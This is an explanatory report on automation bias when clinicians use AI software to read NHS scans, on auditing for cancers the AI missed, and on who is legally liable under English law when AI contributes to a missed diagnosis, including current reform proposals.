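A general warning that software can be wrong seems to have little effect. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for staff who perform ultrasound scans, describes research in which clinicians followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even after being told the system was unreliable. In its draft, the College asks suppliers to state each product's sensitivity and specificity alongside its results. These figures help a hospital choose a product, but a clinician can't use them to identify which scan's result to distrust.

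A measure of uncertainty for each scan might do better. Suppose the software flags X-rays at a score of 0.5. X-rays that score 0.45 and 0.02 would both be unflagged, but the reader has more reason to look again at the first. This would help only if the cancers the software misses tend to score just below the threshold, which hospitals could check on old X-rays of patients later diagnosed with cancer. Explanations are riskier because, according to Sánchez, a persuasive explanation can increase clinicians' trust without helping them tell right from wrong output.

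The trial of 44 doctors shows that people trained in AI can still be misled by its bad advice. All the doctors had the training, so the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse. In *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), the College recommends that staff learn where a given product tends to fail, such as with nodules close to the centre of the chest, and practise overruling it on simulated cases. This seems more promising than a general course, but the guidance cites no trial of this approach.

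In an invented case from the same guidance, a radiographer notices a bleed on a child's brain scan but doesn't alert anyone, assuming that the AI will move the scan up the queue. The software isn't approved for children, so the scan waits for several hours. The radiographer needed to know only that this product didn't cover children, not how AI works in general.

Protected time has the least direct evidence. Fatigue, interruptions and heavy workloads make people less vigilant, so clinicians with more time would probably catch more errors. But none of the nine main studies in Sánchez's review tested this by giving some clinicians more time than others. The NHS could test it fairly cheaply in a simulation before paying for extra time in real clinics.

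### Auditing for missed errors

The College also tells departments to record how often the AI and the radiologist disagree. If disagreements about collapsed lungs rose from 3% to 8% between two audits, for example, the department should review those cases and monitor the software more closely.

Audits find false alarms more easily than misses. At one breast-screening site, an upgrade to the mammography system tripled the share of women the AI flagged for recall, to nearly half. The clinical team noticed, and a new threshold solved the problem. If the upgrade had made the AI flag too few women, the mammogram readers would have had less work and might not have complained.

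The College's simplest audit looks only at scans that the AI flagged, so it can't find cancers that the AI missed. Its more thorough version compares the AI's results with the radiology reports and reviews the disagreements. This finds errors made by either the AI or the radiologist, but not a cancer that both missed. Automation bias would produce that kind of error, because the radiologist would overlook a cancer that the software didn't flag.

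Checking random unflagged scans wouldn't solve this. In the invented chest X-ray example, the 8,925 unflagged scans included 15 cancers, so a random sample of 500 would contain fewer than one cancer on average.

Departments can learn more before the software goes live, by running it in shadow mode. Clinicians don't see the AI's results, so it can't affect what they miss. Suppose 200 patients have a collapsed lung, the radiologists miss 20 of them and the hidden AI flags 12 of those 20. The College's formula gives an "enhanced detection rate" of 6% (12 of 200), but the College also describes the measure as a share of missed cases, which would make it 60% (12 of 20). Under either definition, those 12 cases are the most that the AI's flags could add, because readers will dismiss some correct flags once the software is live.

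### From experiments to NHS departments

The experiments probably exaggerate some effects. In the 2023 mammography study, 30% of the AI's ratings in the main set were wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate. Test sets also contain far more disease than clinicians see in practice. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used equal numbers of mammograms from women with and without cancer, but fewer than 1% of women in NHS screening have cancer. Readers in an experiment also know that no patient will come to harm, and they often lack the earlier scans and medical history that could reveal an error.

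Other differences could make oversight worse in practice. Study participants who see a wrong result every few minutes have reason to stay alert, but clinicians who see one a week may stop expecting errors. Participants also don't have the time pressure of patients waiting. The effect in an NHS department could therefore be larger or smaller than in the laboratory, and it probably varies with the tool.

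The Swedish MASAI trial is a useful corrective because it took place in routine screening. If cancers found between screens count as misses, screening missed 19.5% of cancers with AI and 26.2% without it. Some of the extra cancers found with AI might never have caused harm, and including them would make the AI group's miss rate look too low. Still, any automation bias in the trial didn't cancel out the benefit. The trial cannot show whether radiologists became worse at finding cancers that the AI rated as low-risk.

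Sánchez adds that researchers usually design trials to detect benefits and seldom make them large enough to detect harms. This may be part of the reason the evidence is strong for benefit and weak for harm.

This evidence applies less directly to AI scribes and summaries. Clinicians might overlook a symptom missing from a note for the same reason they might overlook a cancer that the AI didn't flag. But a GP who heard the patient describe the symptom is more likely to notice the omission than a radiologist is to notice a faint shadow.

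### What NHS records could show

HSSIB has not yet published the findings of its investigation of AI scribes in hospitals. In *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026), its interim chief executive, Rosie Benneyworth, said scribes are spreading while their effects on patient safety are "not fully understood". She wants patients and staff to have easy ways to raise concerns. That would reveal more errors, but only those that somebody had noticed, and automation bias mostly produces errors that nobody notices at the time.

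For scans, a better method is to start with patients who turn out to have cancer. The NHS could take everyone diagnosed with lung cancer in a given period, find their chest X-rays from the year before diagnosis, and record whether the software flagged each one and whether the reader reported anything suspicious. Those two facts are enough to calculate *s*, *a*, *b* and M.

LungIMPACT's figures for 558 patients allow a crude version, with *s* at 90.1%, *a* at 10.5%, *b* at 60% and M at 15.4%. But a high *b* doesn't prove that readers relied too much on the software, because the study recorded any abnormality, not just suspected cancer, and some of the tumours were probably invisible on the X-ray.

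To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could run the current software on X-rays from before the hospital bought it, find the cancers it fails to flag, and check how often radiologists had reported them unaided. Suppose radiologists now miss 60% of such cancers. If they used to miss 55%, the missing flag has made little difference. If they used to miss 30%, it has probably made them less careful, unless staffing or workload also changed.

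Measuring *b* requires national data. An estimate to within ten percentage points would need about 100 unflagged cancers, or about 1,000 cancers in all if the software flags 90% of them. At LungIMPACT's cancer rate, that means roughly 167,000 X-rays. A trust that takes 20,000 a year for GPs would need more than eight years to collect them, and would probably have changed its software by then. GPs across England request 167,000 in about a month.

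## Who answers when AI contributes to harm

When the software and a clinician both miss a cancer, the patient has to show what went wrong with a single X-ray, though national data could show how often such misses happen. Suppose a man of 60 with a lasting cough has a chest X-ray at an NHS hospital. The software flags nothing. A radiologist employed by the trust sees no marks on the image and reports it as normal. A year later, a CT scan shows lung cancer that has spread to his bones. When other radiologists review the old X-ray, they can see a small shadow in the left lung.

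In *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026), the Medical Protection Society describes an invented case much like this one and argues that the radiologist and the software company should both be liable. Under the present law in England, the man would probably sue the trust instead.

### What the patient has to prove

To win a negligence claim, the man must prove that his care fell below an acceptable standard and that this harmed him. Courts take the standard from two cases, and *Damned if they do, damned if they don’t*, by the law firm Browne Jacobson, applies them to AI. Under the Bolam test of 1957, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of fellow professionals would have acted the same way. The later Bolitho case added that those professionals' opinion must be logically defensible.

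Missing a cancer is therefore not automatically negligent. Expert radiologists for each side would give their opinion on whether a competent colleague could have reported the X-ray as normal. The man would probably win this part of the case if the shadow was obvious, and lose it if the shadow was so faint that many good radiologists would have overlooked it.

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts chaired by one of England's most senior judges, published a statement on how existing law applies to AI. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) summarises it. The taskforce considers AI legally awkward because its outputs are hard to predict from its inputs, its reasoning is opaque, and users have limited control over what it produces. It still concluded that courts could deal with most cases under ordinary legal principles. Software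 has no legal personality, so a patient cannot sue it, and nobody is liable for its mistakes the way an employer is liable for those of staff.

A radiologist who misses something on a chest X-ray has a weak defence in arguing that the software found nothing, because the radiologist's job is to interpret the whole image and the software is only meant to be a second check. According to the law firm Clyde & Co's analysis for clinical negligence cases, *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), a professional who fails to oversee an AI system's output, or doesn't understand the tool well enough, risks being found negligent.

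A clinician can rely on software reasonably and still be wrong, for example when a risk score rests on data that nobody at the hospital could have checked. Clyde & Co expects the defence in such a case to argue that the claim fails because there was no negligence. The patient would then have to pursue the company that made or supplied the software, and may find that nobody has to pay. Critics usually worry instead that clinicians will take the blame for everything.

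A radiologist could also be negligent for not using AI. The taskforce gives the example of a radiologist who ignores a system that is effective at finding tumours. In June 2026, only half of England's trusts had AI software for chest X-rays, so a radiologist who didn't use it could argue in defence that a responsible body of radiologists also worked without it. That defence will get weaker as the software spreads, particularly for a trust that has paid for the tool and switched it off.

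### Whether an earlier diagnosis would have helped

The man also has to show that a correct report would, more likely than not, have led to a better outcome. Suppose the experts agree that he had a 40% chance of a cure at the time of the X-ray and has almost none now. He could not claim for the lost cure, because he probably would not have been cured even with a correct report. If the chance had been 60%, he could. In either case, he could claim for other harm he can prove, such as months of pain that earlier treatment would have relieved. The family in Medical Protection's example claims partly on this basis.

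When the complaint is that somebody misused AI software or failed to use it, the court also needs to know what the software would have produced if the clinician had used it properly. Clyde & Co warns that this may be hard to reproduce. A general chatbot may answer the same question differently a year later. Scans are easier than most cases because the hospital keeps the image and can analyse it again.

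### Why the trust usually pays

A trust is liable for its employees' negligence at work (vicarious liability). It also owes its patients a non-delegable duty of care, meaning one it cannot hand over to anyone else. The taskforce confirmed that this duty still applies when a trust uses AI to help diagnose patients. Clyde & Co therefore thinks a trust is unlikely to escape liability by arguing that the software was defective. The same duty should help patients when a private company's radiologist reads their X-ray, as often happens, because the trust can't just tell them to sue the company.

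A non-delegable duty is a duty to see that care is taken, not a guarantee of the result. It is unclear how much the duty would help the man if the radiologist, the trust and the manufacturer had all been reasonably careful. NHS guidance on AI scribes described liability for AI in the health service as "complex and largely uncharted", according to Pulse, a news site for GPs.

The trust may also have made mistakes. Suppose it was short of CT slots and had raised the threshold from 0.4 to 0.5, the kind of adjustment that hospitals in the national programme expected to make. If the man's X-ray scored 0.45, the software would have worked as designed, and a management decision would have caused the missing flag. The radiologist might not have known about that decision.

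NHS Resolution runs the schemes that pay the damages. Its guidance confirms that they cover care involving AI, including research and pilot projects. They also cover staff who use AI in ways the trust has not approved, provided they were caring for NHS patients as part of their job. The radiologist in the example would therefore not have to pay the damages personally, although a radiologist in private practice might need their own insurance. The schemes do not cover the cost of defending a criminal charge of gross negligence.

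Because of this indemnity, Medical Protection's claim that doctors could be "wholly liable" is less alarming for NHS staff than it sounds. Public money covers most of the cost. But the radiologist may still have to defend the report in court, and the liability sink argument is partly about who gets blamed.

NHS Resolution says claims are "far more likely" to target the NHS organisation than the software's developer. It advises trusts to record which version of a tool was in use, how clinicians considered its output and why they followed or overrode it. Recording those reasons could take a lot of time. Each radiographer at the Royal Surrey reports about 9,500 chest X-rays a year, so ten seconds of extra typing on each would take about 26 hours a year. An automatic log of what the software displayed, and when the clinician saw it, would take none of the clinician's time and give a court better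 evidence than a stock phrase.

### What the General Medical Council expects

The man could also complain to the GMC, which says doctors remain responsible for the decisions they make when they use AI. Most of the relevant duties are in its general standards, *Good medical practice*, which require doctors to work within the limits of their competence, keep clear records, raise concerns about risks to patients and be open with patients when something goes wrong.

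For the radiologist, this means knowing what the software can detect and reporting a pattern of missed cancers to the trust. It also means helping to explain the mistake to the man after his diagnosis, including the software's part in it. The GMC does not expect a radiologist to audit the software's training data. It generally acts against a doctor's registration only for serious or repeated failings, so a radiologist would be unlikely to lose their career over one missed shadow but could lose it over a habit of approving X-rays without looking at them.

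The GMC's powers also depend on who read the X-ray, because the Health and Care Professions Council regulates reporting radiographers. Neither regulator has power over the company that made the software or the managers who chose its threshold.

### Why product liability law fits software poorly

The man could claim against the manufacturer in two ways. He could try to prove that it was negligent, for example because it released an update without testing it properly. The taskforce thinks that developers of AI for a narrow task will often owe a duty of care to the people the AI affects. Companies that supply general-purpose models are less likely to be liable if somebody else uses those models to build an unforeseeable or poorly tested product. To prove negligence, the man's lawyers would need evidence of how the manufacturer designed and tested its product, most of which only the manufacturer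 has.

His other option is the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which makes a manufacturer liable for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless (strict liability). Parliament designed the Act for physical goods. According to the taskforce, the Act typically covers AI only when the software is part of a physical product. Marks & Clerk, a firm of patent attorneys, treats the courts as having already settled that the Act excludes software.

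Clyde & Co suggests that radiology equipment with built-in AI might count as a product, while a chatbot that a clinician consults probably would not. Chest X-ray software that runs on remote servers, such as qXR, is closer to the chatbot. This distinction is arbitrary, because two patients with the same missed cancer could have different legal rights if one hospital had the software inside its X-ray machine and the other used it over the internet.

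| Claim | What the man must prove, apart from harm | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Against the trust for the radiologist's mistake | No responsible body of radiologists would have reported the X-ray as normal | The shadow may have been faint |
| Against the trust for its own mistake | It chose, set up or monitored the software carelessly | He needs the trust's records |
| Against the manufacturer for negligence | It designed, tested or updated the software carelessly | He needs the company's records |
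| Against the manufacturer under the 1987 Act | The software was a defective product | Software supplied on its own probably isn't a product |

Even if Parliament extended the Act to software, a single missed cancer would not show that the software was defective. Under the Act, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are generally entitled to expect. In the invented example of 10,000 chest X-rays, the software missed 15 of 100 cancers. If the manufacturer had told hospitals to expect a sensitivity of 85%, those 15 misses would match the performance it had described. Every diagnostic test is sometimes incorrect, so Medical Protection is too quick to conclude, in its version of the case, that the company should be liable because the software's analysis was incorrect.

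Suppose instead that an update had reduced the number of flagged cancers from 85 to 80. That looks much more like a defect. But if the update found no new cancers, the earlier version would also have missed 15 of the 20 cancers left unflagged. On those figures alone, there would be only a one in four chance that the man's cancer went unflagged because of the update, which is not enough for him to win. His lawyers could settle the question by running the earlier version on his stored X-ray, if the manufacturer had kept that version.

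He would also have to show that the radiologist would have acted on a flag. A court would often accept this, because readers in LungIMPACT agreed that something was abnormal in about nine out of ten cancer patients whose X-rays the software had flagged, though what they saw was not necessarily the tumour.

If the trust has paid the patient, it can try to recover some of the money from the manufacturer. The Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 allows this only if the manufacturer is also liable to the patient for the same harm. Otherwise, the trust has to rely on its contract with the manufacturer. If the harm involved the discharge summary tool, the trust could be claiming against another NHS body, because NHS England is the tool's manufacturer.

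### The Law Commission's review

The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, is reviewing product liability law. The review's terms of reference, *Product Liability* (2025), describe the 1987 Act as "no longer fit for purpose", partly because of AI. The Commission's public consultation runs from 8 October 2026 to 14 January 2027. The project's web page, *Product liability*, lists the Commission's provisional proposals.

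The Law Commission's central proposal is to count software and AI systems as products, whether they come inside a machine or as a download. This would end the difference between the two hospitals. The Commission also proposes a clearer framework for deciding what makes a product defective. Where evidence is exceptionally hard to obtain, a court could presume the product was defective unless the manufacturer proved otherwise.

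That presumption would probably not help the man much, because anyone can look at his X-ray again and the software's usual miss rate is known. It would be more useful to a patient harmed by a system that had since changed or whose records had disappeared. A regulator or the courts would still have to decide how many missed cancers people are entitled to expect, presumably by comparing the software's performance with its published accuracy and with competing products.

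Claims under the Act currently expire ten years after the manufacturer supplied the product. The Law Commission proposes restarting that period when a producer substantially modifies the product, and allowing 25 years for harm that stays hidden. NHS Resolution has warned that harm from AI may take several years to become apparent, so these changes could matter for slow-growing cancers. The Law Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027, and Parliament would then have to pass a new law.

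The law is likely to change first in Northern Ireland, where patients could soon be able to bring claims that patients in England cannot. A revised European Union directive makes software subject to strict liability and eases the burden of proof in technically complex cases. Member states must adopt it by 9 December 2026, and EU product liability law still applies in Northern Ireland under its post-Brexit arrangements. Medical Protection expects the directive to take effect there even without new legislation from Westminster, while the law firm CMS says in *Product Liability reform* that Northern Ireland will write it into its own law by that date.

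### Device classes and NHS safety standards

Liability law deals with harm after it has happened, while the device rules are meant to prevent it. Those rules depend on the manufacturer's intended purpose, so they cover software sold to detect cancer on X-rays but not a scribe that only summarises consultations.

The UK sorts devices into Class I, IIa, IIb and III, by increasing risk. For most Class I products, the manufacturer registers the device with the MHRA and declares that it complies with the rules. From Class IIa upwards, an independent organisation called an approved body must check the evidence. Annie, the tool behind the false diabetes record, was in Class I. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the National Commission found that manufacturers had placed many AI products in Class I themselves, which left a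 limited understanding of their risks and benefits. It thought some of these products might need outside scrutiny before use.

The class does not decide who is liable. A product can pass every check and still perform badly in a hospital with older X-ray machines. But the intended purpose would matter in the man's claim, because NHS Resolution says lawyers may challenge a trust for using a product outside its regulatory approval. If the manufacturer had excluded patients with metal implants and the man had a pacemaker, the trust would have to explain why it had run the software on his X-ray.

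Two NHS standards also apply to health software in England. DCB0129 is for manufacturers, and DCB0160 is for the organisations that use their products. Both require the manufacturer or organisation to appoint a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician. It must also keep a hazard log, which lists how the system could harm patients and what will reduce each risk, and set out its reasoning in a safety case. A trust can't simply copy the manufacturer's log, because some hazards come from the trust's own staffing and settings.

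Both logs should include the hazard "software misses a cancer and the reader is falsely reassured". A trust might complete the paperwork by listing the radiologist's own reading as the safeguard, but the hazard is expected to weaken the radiologist's judgement. If the man's lawyers obtained the log, it would show that the trust had foreseen the problem and relied on the radiologist's vigilance to prevent it. Hiding the software's marks until the radiologist had read the X-ray would be a stronger safeguard.

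### What the National Commission recommended

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) published its recommendations on 10 September. Its call for evidence, which ran from December 2025 to February 2026, drew 761 responses. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that 73% of respondents did not think the current framework was sufficient to ensure safety and performance, 65% wanted more monitoring of products in use, and 61% thought the requirements for clinical evidence were too weak. People who respond to a call for evidence tend to have strong views, so these percentages are a poor guide to opinion across the health service.

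The Commission, which made 44 recommendations, wants manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators each to have distinct responsibilities for AI. Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare* reports that, under Recommendation 28, contracts should specify who will provide each risk control and meet each regulatory requirement. The Commission hopes this will prevent frontline staff from carrying all the responsibility once a product is in use.

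In the man's case, a good contract might require the manufacturer to notify the trust before any update, keep earlier versions and pay a share of damages if the software fell below its stated accuracy. A small trust negotiating alone with a large supplier may not get those terms. A contract only settles how the trust and the manufacturer divide the cost, and can't give the patient a claim he would not otherwise have.

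Other recommendations are meant to find bad software sooner. Under staged authorisation, hospitals that had shown they were ready would use a new product under close supervision before the MHRA fully authorised it. The Commission compares this to a learner driver's L-plates. Manufacturers could agree the limits of future updates with the regulator in advance, and monitoring would continue for as long as the product was in use. For chest X-ray software, the first hospitals might have a second radiologist read every X-ray the software had not flagged for six months. That would catch some missed cancers and give a much better estimate of the software's real sensitivity.

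The Commission also wants the MHRA to have stronger enforcement powers, including fines for manufacturers that break the rules, and wants the public to be able to look up safety problems with a particular product. Patients should know when the NHS is using AI in their care, partly as a courtesy and partly because it can help them in a claim. If nobody tells the man that software analysed his X-ray, his lawyers may not think to ask for the software's results.

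The Commission was much less specific about compensation. It asked the health department to bring organisations together to make sure patients have redress if their care "falls below what is reasonably expected". That wording is close to the existing test for negligence, so it doesn't obviously help a patient whose clinicians used faulty software with reasonable care.

### Medical Protection's case for strict liability

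Medical Protection wants the government to make AI systems subject to strict liability, with the EU directive as a model. It argues that doctors would use AI more readily if their legal position were clear, that companies would have a stronger reason to make their products safe, and that the NHS would no longer pay for defects it had not caused. It also points out that a doctor risks a negligence claim both by rejecting correct AI advice and by following wrong advice.

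The Commission accepted part of this. It recognised that clinicians risk becoming liability sinks, and agreed that professionals should not answer for risks they cannot realistically manage. But Sarah Townley, Medical Protection's deputy medical director, told Healthcare Management it was "disappointing" that the report made no specific recommendation on product liability law. The omission is surprising because, according to the National AI Commission's minutes, commissioners had agreed at their second meeting that unclear liability was a significant obstacle to adoption. They may have left the subject to the Law Commission, whose consultation opened four weeks later and provisionally proposes much of what Medical Protection had asked for.

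Medical Protection helps doctors pay for their defence and any damages, so it would benefit if manufacturers paid more of the cost. It acknowledges that its two case studies are hypothetical and that the volume of real claims may not be clear for years. The savings it promises the NHS are uncertain, because manufacturers would insure themselves against claims and could add the premium to their prices, so the taxpayer would still pay some of the bill.

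Faulty AI is only partly comparable to other faulty equipment. A surgeon isn't expected to notice a hidden fault in a pacemaker, but a radiologist can examine the same image the software analysed. Strict liability makes most sense for faults the clinician could not have detected, such as an update that lowered the software's sensitivity across many hospitals.

### The case for keeping clinicians accountable

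The taskforce saw no need for separate liability rules for AI. According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, the taskforce distinguished real uncertainty from perceived uncertainty. Few cases have reached court, but judges have applied negligence law to new technology many times. On this view, AI is a tool, and the person who decides to use it is responsible for the result.

There are good practical reasons for this. The man is ill and may not have long to live. He needs one defendant he can identify and that can afford to pay, and the trust meets both conditions. If he first had to find out whether the fault lay with the radiologist, the threshold or an update, the trust and the manufacturer could spend years blaming each other. They can settle who was responsible after he has been compensated. Medical Protection also says that reform should not delay compensation.

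Holding radiologists accountable for cancers that AI misses may make them look more carefully. If the AI's failure to flag a cancer were a complete excuse, a tired radiologist would have less reason to search the rest of the image, and experiments suggest that readers are already less likely to find a cancer when the AI hasn't flagged it. No trial has tested whether the prospect of a legal claim counteracts this. Fear of blame could also lead radiologists to recommend a CT for every doubtful shadow, which would lengthen the queue for patients who need one.

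Even if the radiologist is held to account for missing a visible shadow, the trust should answer for raising the threshold and the manufacturer for an untested update. Medical Protection's main proposal, strict liability for manufacturers, would not reduce the radiologist's responsibility for the report, so it is compatible with a demanding standard for clinicians. A rule that following the software is always reasonable would weaken the clinician's check, but neither Medical Protection nor the Commission has proposed one.

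### Proposals that bind no one yet

The government responded to the Commission on 6 October 2026 in the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). It accepted all 44 recommendations and announced a UK-wide approach, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026). The same day, the MHRA invited applications for the next phase of AI Airlock, a scheme in which companies test AI devices with the regulator. This phase will focus on monitoring products after release.

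Accepting a recommendation does not change the law, and Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) reports ten priorities for the coming year, including accountability and stronger monitoring, but no immediate legal changes. Ministers have promised to reform the device legislation, but Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026) reported in late November that the detail was still being developed. The Health Bill would let ministers create a licensing system in which the MHRA could assess AI devices itself instead of relying on approved bodies. Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026) notes that the Bill leaves the detail to later regulations.

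| Proposal | Position in late 2026 | What would make it binding |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for software | Provisional proposal, open for consultation | A new Act of Parliament |
| Licensing of AI devices by the MHRA | Enabling power in the Health Bill | The Bill, followed by regulations |
| Staged authorisation and fines | Accepted by the government | Changes to the device rules |
| Contracts that divide responsibilities | Accepted by the government | Each trust's agreement with its supplier |
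| The taskforce's view of existing law | Published in July | A court ruling that adopts it |

A trust can already put an indemnity in its next contract, tell patients about the software and keep a log of every threshold it has used. Other changes will take longer. If a radiologist wrongly reports a man's X-ray as normal in December 2026 and he learns of his cancer a year later, the Law Commission will only just have finished its report. His lawyers would still have to argue about what a responsible body of radiologists would have seen.
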